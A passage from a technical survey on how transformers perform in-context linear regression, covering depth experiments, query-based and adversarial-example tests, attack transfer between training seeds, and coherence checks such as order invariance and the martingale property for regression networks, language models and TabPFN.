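If every extra layer ran another iteration, accuracy should keep improving up to the limits of computer arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tested this with transformers of up to 64 layers, on noiseless problems of the same size as in their rescaling test. At first, the error fell faster per layer than it does per step of gradient descent, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' findings. Then it stalled near 10⁻⁸, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent continued to machine precision, an error almost a million times smaller.

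The stall, like the gap to OLS that Hill and colleagues reported, rules out both an exact iteration and an exact posterior formula, but not an iteration with imprecise arithmetic. If each step multiplies the existing error by ρ and adds a new error of size e, the total error stops falling near e/(1 − ρ), regardless of how many steps follow.

Liu and colleagues' tests of single operations make this explanation plausible. Two-layer transformers learned to copy values between positions and to apply linear maps with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Multiplying pairs of numbers was much harder, and even eight-layer models only reached an error of about 10⁻⁶. Larger attention dimensions, more heads and wider feed-forward layers helped little, which fits the proof that a layer of softmax attention cannot multiply exactly.

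The architecture is only part of the cause. The polynomial networks that coped better with rescaling can represent gradient descent very precisely, but standard training reduced the error of such networks only to about 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues attribute this to random variation between small training batches. With a training method that reduced this variation, three-layer polynomial networks learned a single gradient step so precisely that repeating it reduced the error to about 10⁻¹³. The researchers could not get networks to learn the whole algorithm by training on final answers. An architecture that can represent an exact algorithm may therefore not learn it from the usual training loss.

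The usual loss also does little to produce such precision, because once the error is far below the variance of the labels, further improvement barely changes the loss. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is why the last layers of their network progressed more slowly than the middle ones.

### Depth without iterations, and solutions without depth

Extra layers can also help for a reason unrelated to inverting a matrix. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, gave shallow and deep networks the same communication budget, which is the total number of values the network can pool across the examples. Their analysis assumes very long contexts and inputs with equal variance in every direction. These assumptions make XᵀX proportional to the identity matrix, so the network doesn't need to invert it.

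In this setting, depth can help only by letting the values pooled in one layer determine what the next layer pools. With a Gaussian prior, this gives no advantage, because the posterior covariance depends on which directions the network measures and not on the values it obtains. All the measurements can therefore be fixed in advance, so one layer that pools M values does as well as M layers that pool one value each.

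For contrast, Raj and Reddy built a prior from a binary tree. Each node is one coordinate of the weight vector, and each possible weight vector corresponds to a path from the root to a leaf, with zeros off the path. The sign of the weight at a node shows which branch the path takes next. A deep network can follow the path by measuring one coordinate per layer, while a single layer has to spread its measurements over many branches.

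The trained linear attention networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Under the Gaussian prior, deep and one-layer networks reached about the same error, but under the tree prior, deep networks did better than the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could find numerically.

Raj and Reddy also intervened in the computation of an eight-layer network. They ran it on one context, recorded the matrices that select what each layer pools, and inserted these into a run on a context from a different leaf. The error rose sharply if the paths to the two leaves separated near the root and the insertion began in an early layer. It hardly changed if the leaves were close together or the insertion began late. This is stronger evidence than a best-matching number of steps, because the theory predicts in advance which insertions should raise the error.

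These results qualify the idea that the Bayesian account has no consequences for the path. The posterior formula alone has none, but when there is a limit on what each layer can pass on, the prior determines whether a sequence of layers has any advantage. The Gaussian result does not conflict with that of Fu and colleagues, whose contexts had at most 40 examples and a different XᵀX each time. Raj and Reddy point out that depth helps when the input covariance varies between prompts, a result they credit to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*.

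At the other extreme, a very small network may compute a closed-form solution without iterating. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, considers regression with one input variable and an intercept. The least-squares slope is C/V, where C is the covariance of inputs and labels and V is the variance of the inputs. In Hagiwara's two-layer construction, the first layer subtracts the means, the second computes C and V, and layer normalisation divides C by V.

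Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size and checked whether the scaling factor in the second layer's normalisation followed 1/V. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two. One of those two had a test error of 0.000109, while a run with a correlation of 0.35 had a slightly lower error, 0.000095. Networks with the same architecture can apparently reach similar accuracy through different computations. Training also favoured the closed form in this experiment, because the target was the least-squares prediction rather than a noisy label.

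### Gradient descent as an affordable approximation

Panwar and colleagues offer a way to combine the two accounts. They hypothesise that networks too small to match the Bayesian predictor may still be approximating Bayesian inference, and cite work connecting such inference with gradient-based optimisation. Gradient descent would then appear in small networks because it is the closest approximation to the posterior mean that they can implement.

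Part of this proposal is true by construction, because lowering the training loss always brings a network closer to the posterior mean. To add anything beyond this, the proposal has to include a prediction of which approximation a given network will learn.

On the Bayesian account, one layer of linear attention should take the single gradient step that comes closest to ridge regression on average, as Mahankali and colleagues proved. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the layer as simply running gradient descent with whatever step size training finds best. This implies the same step size, so measuring it would not separate the two accounts.

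When an architecture can represent a better procedure than gradient descent, a transformer should learn that procedure if it learns the best one its architecture can represent, but should still learn gradient descent if it has a built-in preference for it. The multi-layer networks trained by von Oswald and colleagues are mild evidence for the first explanation, since they learned GD++, which is more accurate than plain gradient descent.

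Raj and Reddy's one-layer networks provide stronger support. Without feed-forward layers, such a network can only multiply its estimate of the weights by a fixed matrix of limited rank, and under the tree prior its error matched that of the best such matrix. With feed-forward layers, its error matched that of the near-optimal single-layer strategy. Training produced roughly the best predictor within each network's limits, and with feed-forward layers that predictor was not gradient descent.

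But Raj and Reddy found that their deep networks had a higher error than a simple strategy of following the tree one node at a time, and they ruled out short contexts and insufficiently expressive feed-forward layers as the reason. The claim that a network learns the best approximation its architecture allows is therefore too strong for deep networks, because training can miss a better procedure that the architecture seems able to represent.

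The mixture prior that Panwar and colleagues used, in which the first weight is 3 or −3, would allow a more direct test, because neither gradient descent nor GD++ with fixed constants can reproduce its posterior mean. An experimenter could train standard transformers of increasing depth and width on this prior and compare their error with the lowest that GD++ could achieve with the same number of layers. If the proposal is right, the transformers should beat GD++ as soon as they are large enough to represent a better predictor, well before they match the posterior mean. If they stay close to GD++ at sizes where a hand-built network does better, the architecture or the training method favours gradient descent for some other reason. Each size would need several training runs, because Hagiwara's ten networks reached similar errors in very different ways.

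## Chosen queries and adversarially altered examples

An experimenter can draw the context from the training distribution and choose only the query. Every candidate predictor multiplies a weight vector by the query, so each chosen query measures one component of the network's implied weight vector. A more aggressive test is to alter the examples themselves, searching for changes that force the network to output a particular number.

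### Tests that vary only the query

Garg and colleagues tried several kinds of query on their 20-dimensional network, which had trained on noiseless labels. These are the errors, as fractions of the label variance:

| Query | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn as in training | – | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| In a different orthant from the examples | – | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Equal to one of the examples | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
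| Orthogonal to all the examples | about 1 | – | – |

The orthogonal query separates the fewest rival methods. With an isotropic prior, the posterior mean, OLS, ridge regression, plain gradient descent and Newton's iteration all predict zero. The query's label is then independent of the context, so the error, in units of the label variance, equals 1 plus the mean square of the network's predictions. An error close to 1 therefore means the predictions were close to zero. This excludes nearest-neighbour averages, which would not predict zero, but even a network with 0.2 million parameters passed the test. As derived earlier, the test becomes useful only for networks trained on correlated weights or inputs.

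When the query repeats an example, OLS makes no error. With ten examples and the step size that works best on average, a single gradient step would have an error of about 0.24, compared with the network's 0.001. Mild shrinkage is harder to detect, because a repeated query lies mostly along directions that the examples cover well. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 would have an error of about 0.004. A network could also pass this test by finding the matching example and copying its label, without doing any regression.

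In the orthant test, the example inputs share the strong direction described earlier, but that direction accounts for only a twentieth of a typical query's squared length. A single gradient step of the usual size would overestimate the coefficient along it so much that the predictions would be worse than always predicting zero. The network's error of 0.004 rules out both the single gradient step and nearest-neighbour methods. The test does not separate OLS from the posterior formula, since both are exact with 20 or more examples.

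Garg and colleagues also fixed the context and moved the query away from the origin in a random direction. With 10, 20 or 40 examples, the predictions stayed close to the straight line that OLS gives, as long as the query's length was near the usual range (about 2.7 to 6.3 for 99% of inputs). The departures at extreme lengths are equally strong evidence against all the candidates, which differ only in the slope of the line they predict.

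If a predictor is linear in the query, the gradient of its prediction with respect to the query is its full weight vector. Garg and colleagues computed the cosine between the model's gradient and the projection of the true weights onto the span of the example inputs. With noiseless labels, this projection is the OLS solution. The cosine, averaged over 1,280 prompts, was almost 1 at every context length.

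For one gradient step, the cosine would be about 0.80 with 10 examples, 0.70 with 20 and 0.81 with 40, so this test also rules out that procedure. The test provides much less evidence about ridge regression, because with a penalty of 1 the cosine would be about 0.95 with 20 examples and above 0.99 with 40. Like any cosine, the measure also can't detect uniform shrinkage.

### Forcing a prediction by altering examples

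*Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies "hijacking attacks". The attacker picks a target value, then changes one or more of a user's examples so that the network outputs that value for the user's query. The attacker may change only inputs, only labels, or both.

Their theorem covers one layer of linear attention, trained by gradient flow on noiseless problems. At any point in training, such a layer predicts

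ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀWx

for a context of M examples and some nonzero matrix W. The examples enter as a plain sum. To reach a target t, the attacker works out what the other M − 1 terms contribute and chooses the remaining pair (x′, y′) so that

y′ x′ᵀWx = Mt − Σ yᵢxᵢᵀWx,

where the sum runs over the unaltered examples. If x′ is an ordinary random input, dividing by x′ᵀWx gives the label that hits the target. If y′ is any fixed nonzero label, an input of the right length along Wx does the same. One altered pair is therefore enough for any target, whatever W training has produced.

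An altered input-label pair may look unusual. With 40 training examples in 20 dimensions, the trained layer predicts about Σ yᵢxᵢᵀx / 61, and a typical label has magnitude about 4.5. An attacker who changes only the label of a typical example must change it by about 61 to move the prediction by 4.5. The attacker could also keep the label at a typical 4.5 and use an input that points along the query and is about three times as long as usual.

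OLS has the same weakness because it is also linear in the labels. It predicts Σ aᵢyᵢ, with coefficients aᵢ that depend only on the inputs, so changing any label with a nonzero coefficient can produce any output. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a change of about 28 in one label typically moves the OLS prediction by 4.5. Ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration with fixed constants are vulnerable for the same reason, as is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of known variance. A Bayesian predictor would discount outlying labels only if its noise model allowed for them. A successful label attack therefore supports neither account.

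Attacks on a single input can, in principle, distinguish OLS from one step of gradient descent. If the attacker lengthens one input and keeps its label, OLS has to fit that ordinary label with a very long input, which limits how far its prediction can shift. With 40 examples, the shift cannot go much beyond 15 in either direction. This is more than enough to reach ordinary targets, but not a target of 1,000, which one gradient step could reach. A network's failure at such a target would still be hard to interpret, because extremely long inputs also make its arithmetic unreliable.

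Anwar and colleagues had no formula for the altered examples in GPT-2-style networks, so they searched for them by gradient descent on the squared distance between the prediction and the target. Changing one input was usually enough to bring the eight-layer network's prediction very close to the target. Attacks on labels generally required changing several, which they contrast with the linear layer.

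That contrast probably reflects the search more than the network. The same kind of search also did poorly when altering single labels on OLS, where changing one label is provably enough. It ran for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, which for a typical label closes only about 40% of the gap to the target.

Longer contexts weakened the effect of altering a fixed number of examples, but not of altering a fixed proportion. This is expected of any rule that spreads its weight over the examples. Adding layers did not consistently improve robustness.

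Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that depth does help against a different kind of misleading context. Their misleading examples are correctly labelled, but they lie on the boundary between two classes, close to the query, and have the opposite label to it. They model an L-layer linear transformer as L gradient steps with the best possible step sizes and starting point, and show that a deeper network can resist more of these examples. The examples are constructed without using the network's weights, so the algorithmic account predicts the effect of depth in advance. By contrast, an attacker who optimises against a particular network can exploit any flaw in it, including flaws unrelated to the algorithm.

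### Which attacks carry over

If two predictors follow the same rule, an attack computed on one should also work on the other, so transfer tests whether they are the same. Anwar and colleagues used targets of the form ((1 − α)w + αw′)ᵀx, where w is the true weight vector, w′ is orthogonal to it and α runs from 0 to 1. Their networks had 2 to 16 layers and trained on 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. For each architecture, they tested three seeds on 1,000 prompts each.

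| Attack computed on | Tested on | Altered examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula for one linear layer | A trained linear layer | 1 input or 1 label | Error relative to the target near zero |
| The formula for one linear layer | GPT-2-style networks | 1 input or 1 label | Predictions change but miss the target |
| OLS | GPT-2-style networks | 3 inputs or 7 labels | Some networks stay close to OLS, others do not |
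| GPT-2-style networks | OLS | 3 inputs or 7 labels | Larger disagreement for input attacks |
| A network with 3 or 6 layers | Same architecture, new seed | 3 inputs | Transfers well |
| A larger network | Same architecture, new seed | 3 inputs | Transfers worse as depth grows |

Anwar and colleagues conclude from the second row that GPT-2-style networks do not carry out one step of gradient descent. They are right, but ordinary prompts already show this. With 40 examples, one step leaves an error of about a third of the label variance, hundreds of times the error of the networks trained by Garg and colleagues. The result also isn't evidence against OLS. A label computed to move the linear layer's prediction to a target moves the OLS prediction about 1.6 times as far on average, with a lot of scatter, so OLS would miss the target too.

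The comparison with OLS is more informative. When prompts were altered to deceive either OLS or a network, the predictions of OLS and the network moved further apart as α approached 1. For input attacks, the gap was considerably larger when the attack targeted the network than when it targeted OLS. For label attacks, this difference appeared only in the 12- and 16-layer networks. The 16-layer network behaved anomalously throughout. Anwar and colleagues infer that transformers have weaknesses that OLS lacks.

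The results across seeds are the most surprising, because the networks share their architecture and training distribution. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2025), the revised version of the study, stresses that the larger networks perform similarly on ordinary prompts even though attacks transfer poorly between them. Anwar and colleagues suggest that these networks may implement different algorithms.

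### Whether poor transfer means a different algorithm

Poor transfer shows that two networks compute different functions on altered prompts. Concluding that they use different algorithms requires further argument, because poor transfer has at least two other explanations.

Training does not determine the answers on adversarially altered prompts. Like the earlier rule that used only the first 20 pairs, weighted least squares with any positive weights on the examples gives exact answers on noiseless training prompts with 40 examples. Once an attacker alters one example, the prompt generally lies outside the support of the training distribution, and different weights give different answers.

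In one dimension, for instance, suppose that both examples have x = 1 and y = 2. Least squares estimates w = 2 whether it weights the examples equally or 3 to 1. An attacker can force the equal-weight rule to estimate 5 by changing the second label to 8, but the 3-to-1 rule then estimates 3.5. The attack fails to transfer, although both rules are least squares and both are perfect on clean data.

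Repeating the experiment on networks trained with noisy labels would remove much of this freedom, because equal weights are then the best choice. If attacks with moderately altered labels still failed to transfer between seeds, unequal weighting would be a less likely explanation.

The other explanation is approximation error. Suppose a network's prediction is the OLS prediction plus a small error that varies with the prompt. Only an attack on the network is optimized to exploit this error. With three altered inputs, the attacker can adjust 60 numbers. If the error changes roughly linearly over the range of the attack, the best direction in those 60 dimensions changes it √60, or nearly eight, times as much as a random direction does. With seven altered labels, the factor is only √7, or about 2.6. This would explain why input attacks showed a clear asymmetry and most label attacks did not.

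Some vulnerability may come from the position encoding rather than the regression rule. *Impact of Positional Encoding*, a theoretical analysis of single-layer transformers for in-context regression, finds that a trainable position encoding widens the generalisation gap, and widens it more under attack. Two models trained from different seeds could therefore respond differently to the same altered example if they learned different position vectors.

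A network's robustness to altered prompts depends heavily on which prompts it has seen in training. Anwar and colleagues took networks that had trained normally for 500,000 steps and trained them for another 100,000 on altered prompts. The networks became much more robust, roughly matching those that had seen altered prompts from the start. Training on prompts with three altered examples also made them more robust to prompts with seven. Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly with training against input attacks and moderately with training against label attacks.

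A predictor that is linear in the labels cannot resist label attacks of unlimited size, so a network that resisted them would no longer be using any fixed-constant procedure. The same architecture can evidently implement different rules, depending partly on the training prompts. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a related result for classification, in which adversarial training leads linear transformers to a robust version of the Bayes classifier. When the training distribution includes altered prompts, optimality on that distribution does constrain the answers to them.

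Even with these qualifications, the disagreement between seeds is evidence against a strong form of claim (c), that transformers trained on this distribution all run the same named procedure. If they all ran converged OLS, or Newton's iteration with the same constants, attacks would transfer between them. The disagreement counts equally against claim (b), since the posterior formula, in its OLS limit, gives only one answer for each prompt. At most one group of seeds can follow any one such rule on altered prompts, and possibly none does.

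Other experiments also found differences between runs. The networks that Garg and colleagues trained from different seeds disagreed on rescaled inputs. In 30 or more dimensions, they also differed widely on the orthant test and on inputs with very unequal variances. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* reports a training run in which a small transformer seemed not to use the layer-normalisation division that the construction relies on. Akyürek and colleagues had concluded that the algorithm changes with a network's capacity and the noise in its data. Those factors cannot explain differences between seeds, because both are the same when only the seed changes.

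Good transfer between the networks with three and six layers is consistent with small networks having fewer ways to reach a low loss, which makes separate runs more likely to learn the same rule. Claims that a network uses a specific procedure are therefore safer for small networks, and the proofs that training produces a network that performs one gradient step concern the smallest ones.

### Querying where two rivals differ most

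The most revealing query, derived earlier, avoids most of these problems. The context comes unaltered from the training distribution. The query has an ordinary length and points along δ, the difference between the weight vectors that two competing predictors compute from that context. Neither the context nor the query is optimised against the network, so the test does not select for inputs that expose the network's flaws.

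In practice, the experimenter first fixes each rival's constants on a separate set of contexts. For each new context, the query is x = √d δ/‖δ‖, and the result is the score

r = (f(x) − ŵ_Bᵀx) / δᵀx, with δ = ŵ_A − ŵ_B,

where f(x) is the network's prediction. A score of 1 matches rival A and a score of 0 matches rival B. A second query of the same length, orthogonal to δ, serves as a control. Both rivals make the same prediction there, so any departure from it measures the network's own error.

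For 40 examples in 20 dimensions with noise of variance 1, the mean squared gap between the predictions of OLS and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 is only about 0.1 on ordinary queries. On queries along δ, the difference between their weight vectors, it is about 2. The network of Garg and colleagues had a mean squared error of about 0.012 on noiseless prompts, so queries along δ could clearly show whether a similarly accurate network is closer to OLS or ridge.

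The gain is smaller if the network's errors also lie along δ. For this pair of rivals, δ points mainly towards directions with small eigenvalues, which are the hardest for a network to handle. The orthogonal control would not detect this problem. A better choice would be a pair that differs in well-covered directions, such as ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent in the earlier worked example.

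The method extends to any rival with a known weight vector. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (2026) gives the filter for principal component regression, which keeps the OLS coefficient along directions whose eigenvalue exceeds a threshold and drops the rest. This filter usually differs most from that of ridge regression near the threshold. The paper also covers partial least squares, whose filter is a polynomial with coefficients fitted to the labels. Conjugate gradient computes the same estimate as partial least squares, so δ can be computed for it too.

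No published study appears to have run this test on a transformer trained for in-context regression. The closest is Fu and colleagues' comparison of implied weight vectors. Those vectors are enough for a first version of the test, because replacing f(x) in the score with the recovered weight vector times x gives an estimate of r without new queries. The gradient that Garg and colleagues computed could be used in place of the recovered vector. Querying the network directly along δ would still be useful, because random queries in 20 dimensions almost never point in that direction, and the network may not be linear there.

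Running the test on several seeds would also help to interpret the attacks. If large networks with different seeds gave the same score on unaltered contexts, their disagreement under attack would probably come from prompts for which training did not determine their predictions. If the scores differed by more than the controls could explain, no single rule would describe these networks even on unaltered contexts.

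## Coherence checks and recovered beliefs

Most tests so far compare a network's predictions with ones the experimenter can compute from a candidate model. A network that matches none of the candidates could still be Bayesian under an untested prior. Coherence checks address this possibility by comparing the network's predictions with one another. Any network that updates a fixed prior and treats the examples as independent given the task must pass these checks, whatever the prior.

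### Reordering the examples

When examples are independent given the task, the probability of their labels is a product with one factor per example, so the posterior does not depend on their order under any prior. The results of OLS and gradient descent on the whole context do not depend on the order either, but the result of online gradient descent does.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that averaging a predictor over all orderings of the examples never raises its expected squared error. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the Bayes gap. Let f_π be the network's prediction for ordering π, f̄ its average over orderings, and m the posterior mean. Then, averaging over π,

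E[(f_π − m)²] = (f̄ − m)² + E[(f_π − f̄)²].

Computing the last term does not require knowing the prior. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 across orderings of the examples, the network's mean squared gap from the posterior mean is at least 0.01.

Reordering noisy examples would also detect the rules mentioned earlier that noiseless training cannot rule out, such as solving for w from the first 20 pairs or weighting some positions more than others.

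Some architectures automatically pass the check that predictions don't depend on the order of the examples. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) point out in *TabMGP* that TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables to predict a label from labelled rows in its prompt, ignores the order of those rows by design. GPT-2-style networks are not guaranteed to pass, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

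They can still learn to be nearly insensitive to order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested a transformer of this type on logistic regression, which predicts binary labels. Shuffling the order of the prior datasets in the prompt changed its predictive distribution by an average symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0002. The model's divergence from an oracle predictor was 0.005, so sensitivity to order explains little of the remaining error.

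Comparing overall accuracy is a weaker test. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) scores over a million random reorderings per model, but each score is an average over 4,096 tasks. If the effects of order are independent across tasks, the standard deviation of that average is 64 times smaller than that of the score on a single task. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) found that a plain sequential decoder did substantially worse at Gaussian-process regression than a model that ignores the order of its context. Sensitivity to order may explain part of the gap, but the comparison does not measure how much.

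### Adding the model's own predictions

The second check tests how predictions change as the context grows. The experimenter draws a new input x′, samples a label y′ from the model's own predictive distribution, and adds the pair to the context. The pair contains no new information about the task, so the prediction for any other query x should stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property.

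For a posterior mean, the proof takes two lines. Write D for the context and m(D) = E[wᵀx | D] for the prediction. By the law of total expectation,

E[m(D, x′, y′) | D] = E[E[wᵀx | D, x′, y′] | D]
= E[wᵀx | D] = m(D).

Ridge regression has this property for any fixed penalty. Suppose ŵ minimises the penalised error on the original examples, and the new label is the prediction ŵᵀx′. The new pair adds the term (ŵᵀx′ − wᵀx′)² to the error. This term is never negative and is zero at w = ŵ, so ŵ still minimises the total. The same argument applies to OLS.

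Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps generally lacks the property. With the single example x = 1, y = 1 and the 14 steps of size 0.05 from the earlier worked example, it predicts 0.512 for the query 1. After the pair (1, 0.512) is added to the data, it predicts 0.583. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 0.5 both before and after its own prediction, (1, 0.5), is added.

One layer of linear attention drifts in the other direction, toward smaller predictions. After training on prompts of 40 noiseless pairs in 20 dimensions, the optimal layer predicts 0.66 times the average of yᵢxᵢᵀx for a new input x. If it then labels another 40 inputs one at a time, adding each labeled pair to the prompt, its predictions shrink by about 21% on average.

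The prior that makes early-stopped gradient descent look Bayesian depends on the inputs in the prompt, so adding an example changes the prior. The martingale test detects this change, which makes the claim that a network is "Bayesian under some prior" easier to refute.

Online gradient descent passes this test, because a label equal to its current prediction leaves no error to correct. The two checks therefore catch different procedures:

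| Procedure | Examples reordered | Model's own labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean under a fixed prior | No change | No change on average |
| OLS, or ridge with any fixed penalty | No change | No change on average |
| Gradient descent or Newton's iteration, stopped early | No change | Usually drifts |
| Online gradient descent, one pass | Changes | No change on average |

A network that fails either check by more than its approximation error is not computing a posterior mean under any fixed prior that treats the examples as independent given the task. A network could still pass both checks with the wrong prior, as ridge regression with the wrong penalty does. Passing also wouldn't show how the network computes its predictions, because Newton's iteration on XᵀX + λI, run to convergence, gives the same predictions as the closed formula for ridge regression.

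Networks trained on squared error output only a single number, so the experimenter cannot sample labels from them. This does not matter for the procedures in the lower three rows or for a Gaussian prior with known noise. Their predictions are linear in the labels, so the experimenter can use the network's prediction as the new label. Other priors require a network that outputs a full distribution.

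### Language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all released by 2023. The prompts contained coin flips, draws from a Gaussian, or short descriptions of whether patients had a symptom and a disease, along with a statement that the observations were independent draws from one distribution.

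Each model then generated many continuations. One statistic compared the average of the first half of a continuation with that of the second half, and another compared products of values at different distances. If the martingale property holds, both statistics should be close to zero. Falck and his co-authors checked them against the range that a reference Bayesian model produced under the same sampling procedure.

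Most models stayed within that range when given 50 observed coin flips and continuations of 25, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent with continuations of 100. In the Gaussian experiment, which used 100 observations and continuations of 50, every tested model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the patient descriptions.

Falck and his co-authors conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The short continuations are better evidence for this because small errors accumulate in longer ones. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step does so at least once in 63% of continuations of length 100, but in only 22% of those of length 25. They therefore concentrated on shorter continuations and removed outliers.

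The result also depends on what "Bayesian" means. Any model that generates text token by token defines a single joint distribution over sequences, so its forecasts of one particular future observation are automatically consistent on average. The test compares forecasts for different positions, so a Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change over time could fail it. The experiments therefore refute the claim that these models perform Bayesian inference while treating the observations as interchangeable. A language model has learned from text, where order matters, and its forecasts may still depend partly on order even when the prompt states that order is irrelevant. This explanation is less plausible for networks trained only on regression, since all their training examples are interchangeable.

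### Attempts on TabPFN

TabPFN is closer to the regression networks, because it is trained on synthetic tables whose rows are independent given the process that generated them. It also outputs a distribution over labels. Its insensitivity to row order does not guarantee the martingale property, since early-stopped gradient descent is also insensitive to row order but lacks that property.

There is little evidence on whether TabPFN has the martingale property. Later papers credit Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, with showing that it does not, but the revised version of that paper instead cites Falck and colleagues' results on language models. Nagler and Rügamer's method uses TabPFN only for the first prediction, then switches to an update rule that satisfies the property by construction.

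Ng and colleagues tested a weaker condition, which allows the expected prediction to drift as long as the total drift over an infinite continuation is finite. They started from 100 rows with two features and a binary label, let TabPFN label up to 1,000 more, and added up the drift at ten query points. The condition requires this total to level off, but it did not. However, the test sums absolute differences, so rounding errors add to the total even if the true drift is zero. Ng and colleagues say that at this length they cannot distinguish a real departure from numerical error.

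They also constructed 95% credible sets for regression coefficients from the continuations. In their linear regression experiments, these sets contained the target coefficients in 90% to 100% of trials, though coverage fell to 78% in one synthetic classification experiment. Good coverage makes the method useful, but a model can achieve it without being coherent.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) weakens the condition further, so that drifts in opposite directions can cancel. A small transformer trained on coin flips was consistent with this version, but the checks on TabPFN remain inconclusive. Each relaxation also makes a pass less informative about the Bayesian account, because the weaker conditions ensure that predictions settle down over a long continuation, and the predictions of many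 non-Bayesian rules do too.

### Two posteriors with the same mean

Mean predictions alone can fail to identify even a coherent model's prior. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei give an example with two weights and the single observation x = (1, 1), y = 1. They compare a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which combines a high probability of weights near zero with a wide distribution for the rest. Under both, the posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the mean prediction for the query (1, −1) is 0.

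The two priors give very different predictive distributions for the label at (1, −1). Under the Gaussian prior, the label is most likely to be near 0. Under the spike-and-slab prior, the distribution has peaks near 1 and −1, because given the observation, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but either could be the larger one. The mean prediction is 0, which is an unlikely value for the label.

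The means are equal because this prompt is symmetric, and they can differ on other prompts. Suppose the sparse prior makes exactly one weight non-zero, each with equal probability, and draws it from N(0, 1). For the noiseless observation x = (2, 1), y = 1, the posterior mean is about (0.21, 0.58), compared with (0.4, 0.2) under a standard Gaussian prior. Mean predictions can therefore separate these priors only on suitable prompts, whereas a method that recovers the whole posterior could also separate them on the original prompt.

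### Recovering beliefs from continuations

Aswadi, Ma and Wei recover a posterior by letting the network generate data and then fitting a regression to the result. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a prompt of example pairs, or with no examples to recover the prior.
2. Draw a new input from N(0, I), obtain the network's distribution over its label, and sample a label from it.
3. Add the pair to the context and repeat until the sequence is long.
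4. Fit OLS to the whole sequence. The fitted weight vector is one approximate draw from the network's posterior.
5. Return to the original prompt and repeat with new random draws.

The justification is a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If a model gives every ordering of an infinite sequence the same probability, its sequences have the same distribution as ones produced by drawing a task once and generating each observation independently from it. We can therefore infer which task the model has in effect drawn from one long continuation, and how probable each task is from many such continuations.

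Aswadi, Ma and Wei replaced the usual single-number output with probabilities for 256 intervals between −10 and 10 so that they could sample labels. Their regression experiments used two-layer networks, with d = 8 and σ² = 0.25. They trained one network for each of 17 values of the task diversity M, from 1 to 65,536. Prompts had eight pairs and continuations added 56, for a total of 64, which was the training length. At that length, OLS has an error of about 0.07 per coordinate, small enough to distinguish tasks whose coordinates typically differ by more than 1.

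For a network trained on eight tasks, 3,000 continuations from an empty prompt produced weight vectors clustered near those tasks, matching the training prior. On a prompt from a training task, the recovered posterior matched the memorising posterior. Across networks and training checkpoints, the recovered posteriors showed the task-diversity threshold and the temporary resemblance to ridge regression described earlier.

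The match on the training task is fairly easy to achieve. Eight random tasks in eight dimensions lie far apart, and after eight pairs with this little noise, the memorising posterior puts almost all its probability on one of them, so a network only has to identify the right task and keep generating labels from it. Prompts with a single pair would often leave several tasks plausible, so they would test whether the network divides its probability among them correctly. The match with the prior is more informative, because without examples all eight tasks should appear equally often.

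Researchers can also estimate a posterior without generating continuations. Fortini and colleagues use Δₖ, the change in the model's prediction after the k-th observed example. In the simplest version of their result, the posterior variance after n examples is approximately V/n, where V is the average of k²Δₖ². This approximation closely reproduced the exact posterior of a coin's bias after 200 flips, but it depends on conditions that nobody has verified for TabPFN.

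Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, instead trained a transformer to output posterior samples directly. The samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method. Transformers can evidently learn to represent a whole posterior, but this does not show that a network trained only to predict labels does so.

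### The prompt that matched neither reference

Aswadi, Ma and Wei also gave the network trained on eight tasks a prompt from a new task. The posterior they recovered matched neither the memorising posterior nor the generalising one. They suggest that the network's posterior may actually differ from both on unfamiliar prompts, or that its continuations may not be samples from any posterior, but they say they do not know which explanation is correct.

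The second explanation is possible because Aswadi and colleagues did not verify the conditions that the method relies on. De Finetti's theorem requires the model to treat observations as interchangeable. Weaker conditions, such as those tested on TabPFN, would be enough for long continuations to settle on a task, but no practical test can establish that a trained network meets them. Where the recovered distribution matches a known posterior, Aswadi and colleagues argue that the match validates the result. They had no such match on the new task.

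If the continuations are valid samples, the mismatch also rules out the mixed prior discussed earlier (the training tasks plus a small Gaussian component), because that prior would give almost exactly the generalising posterior on a typical new task.

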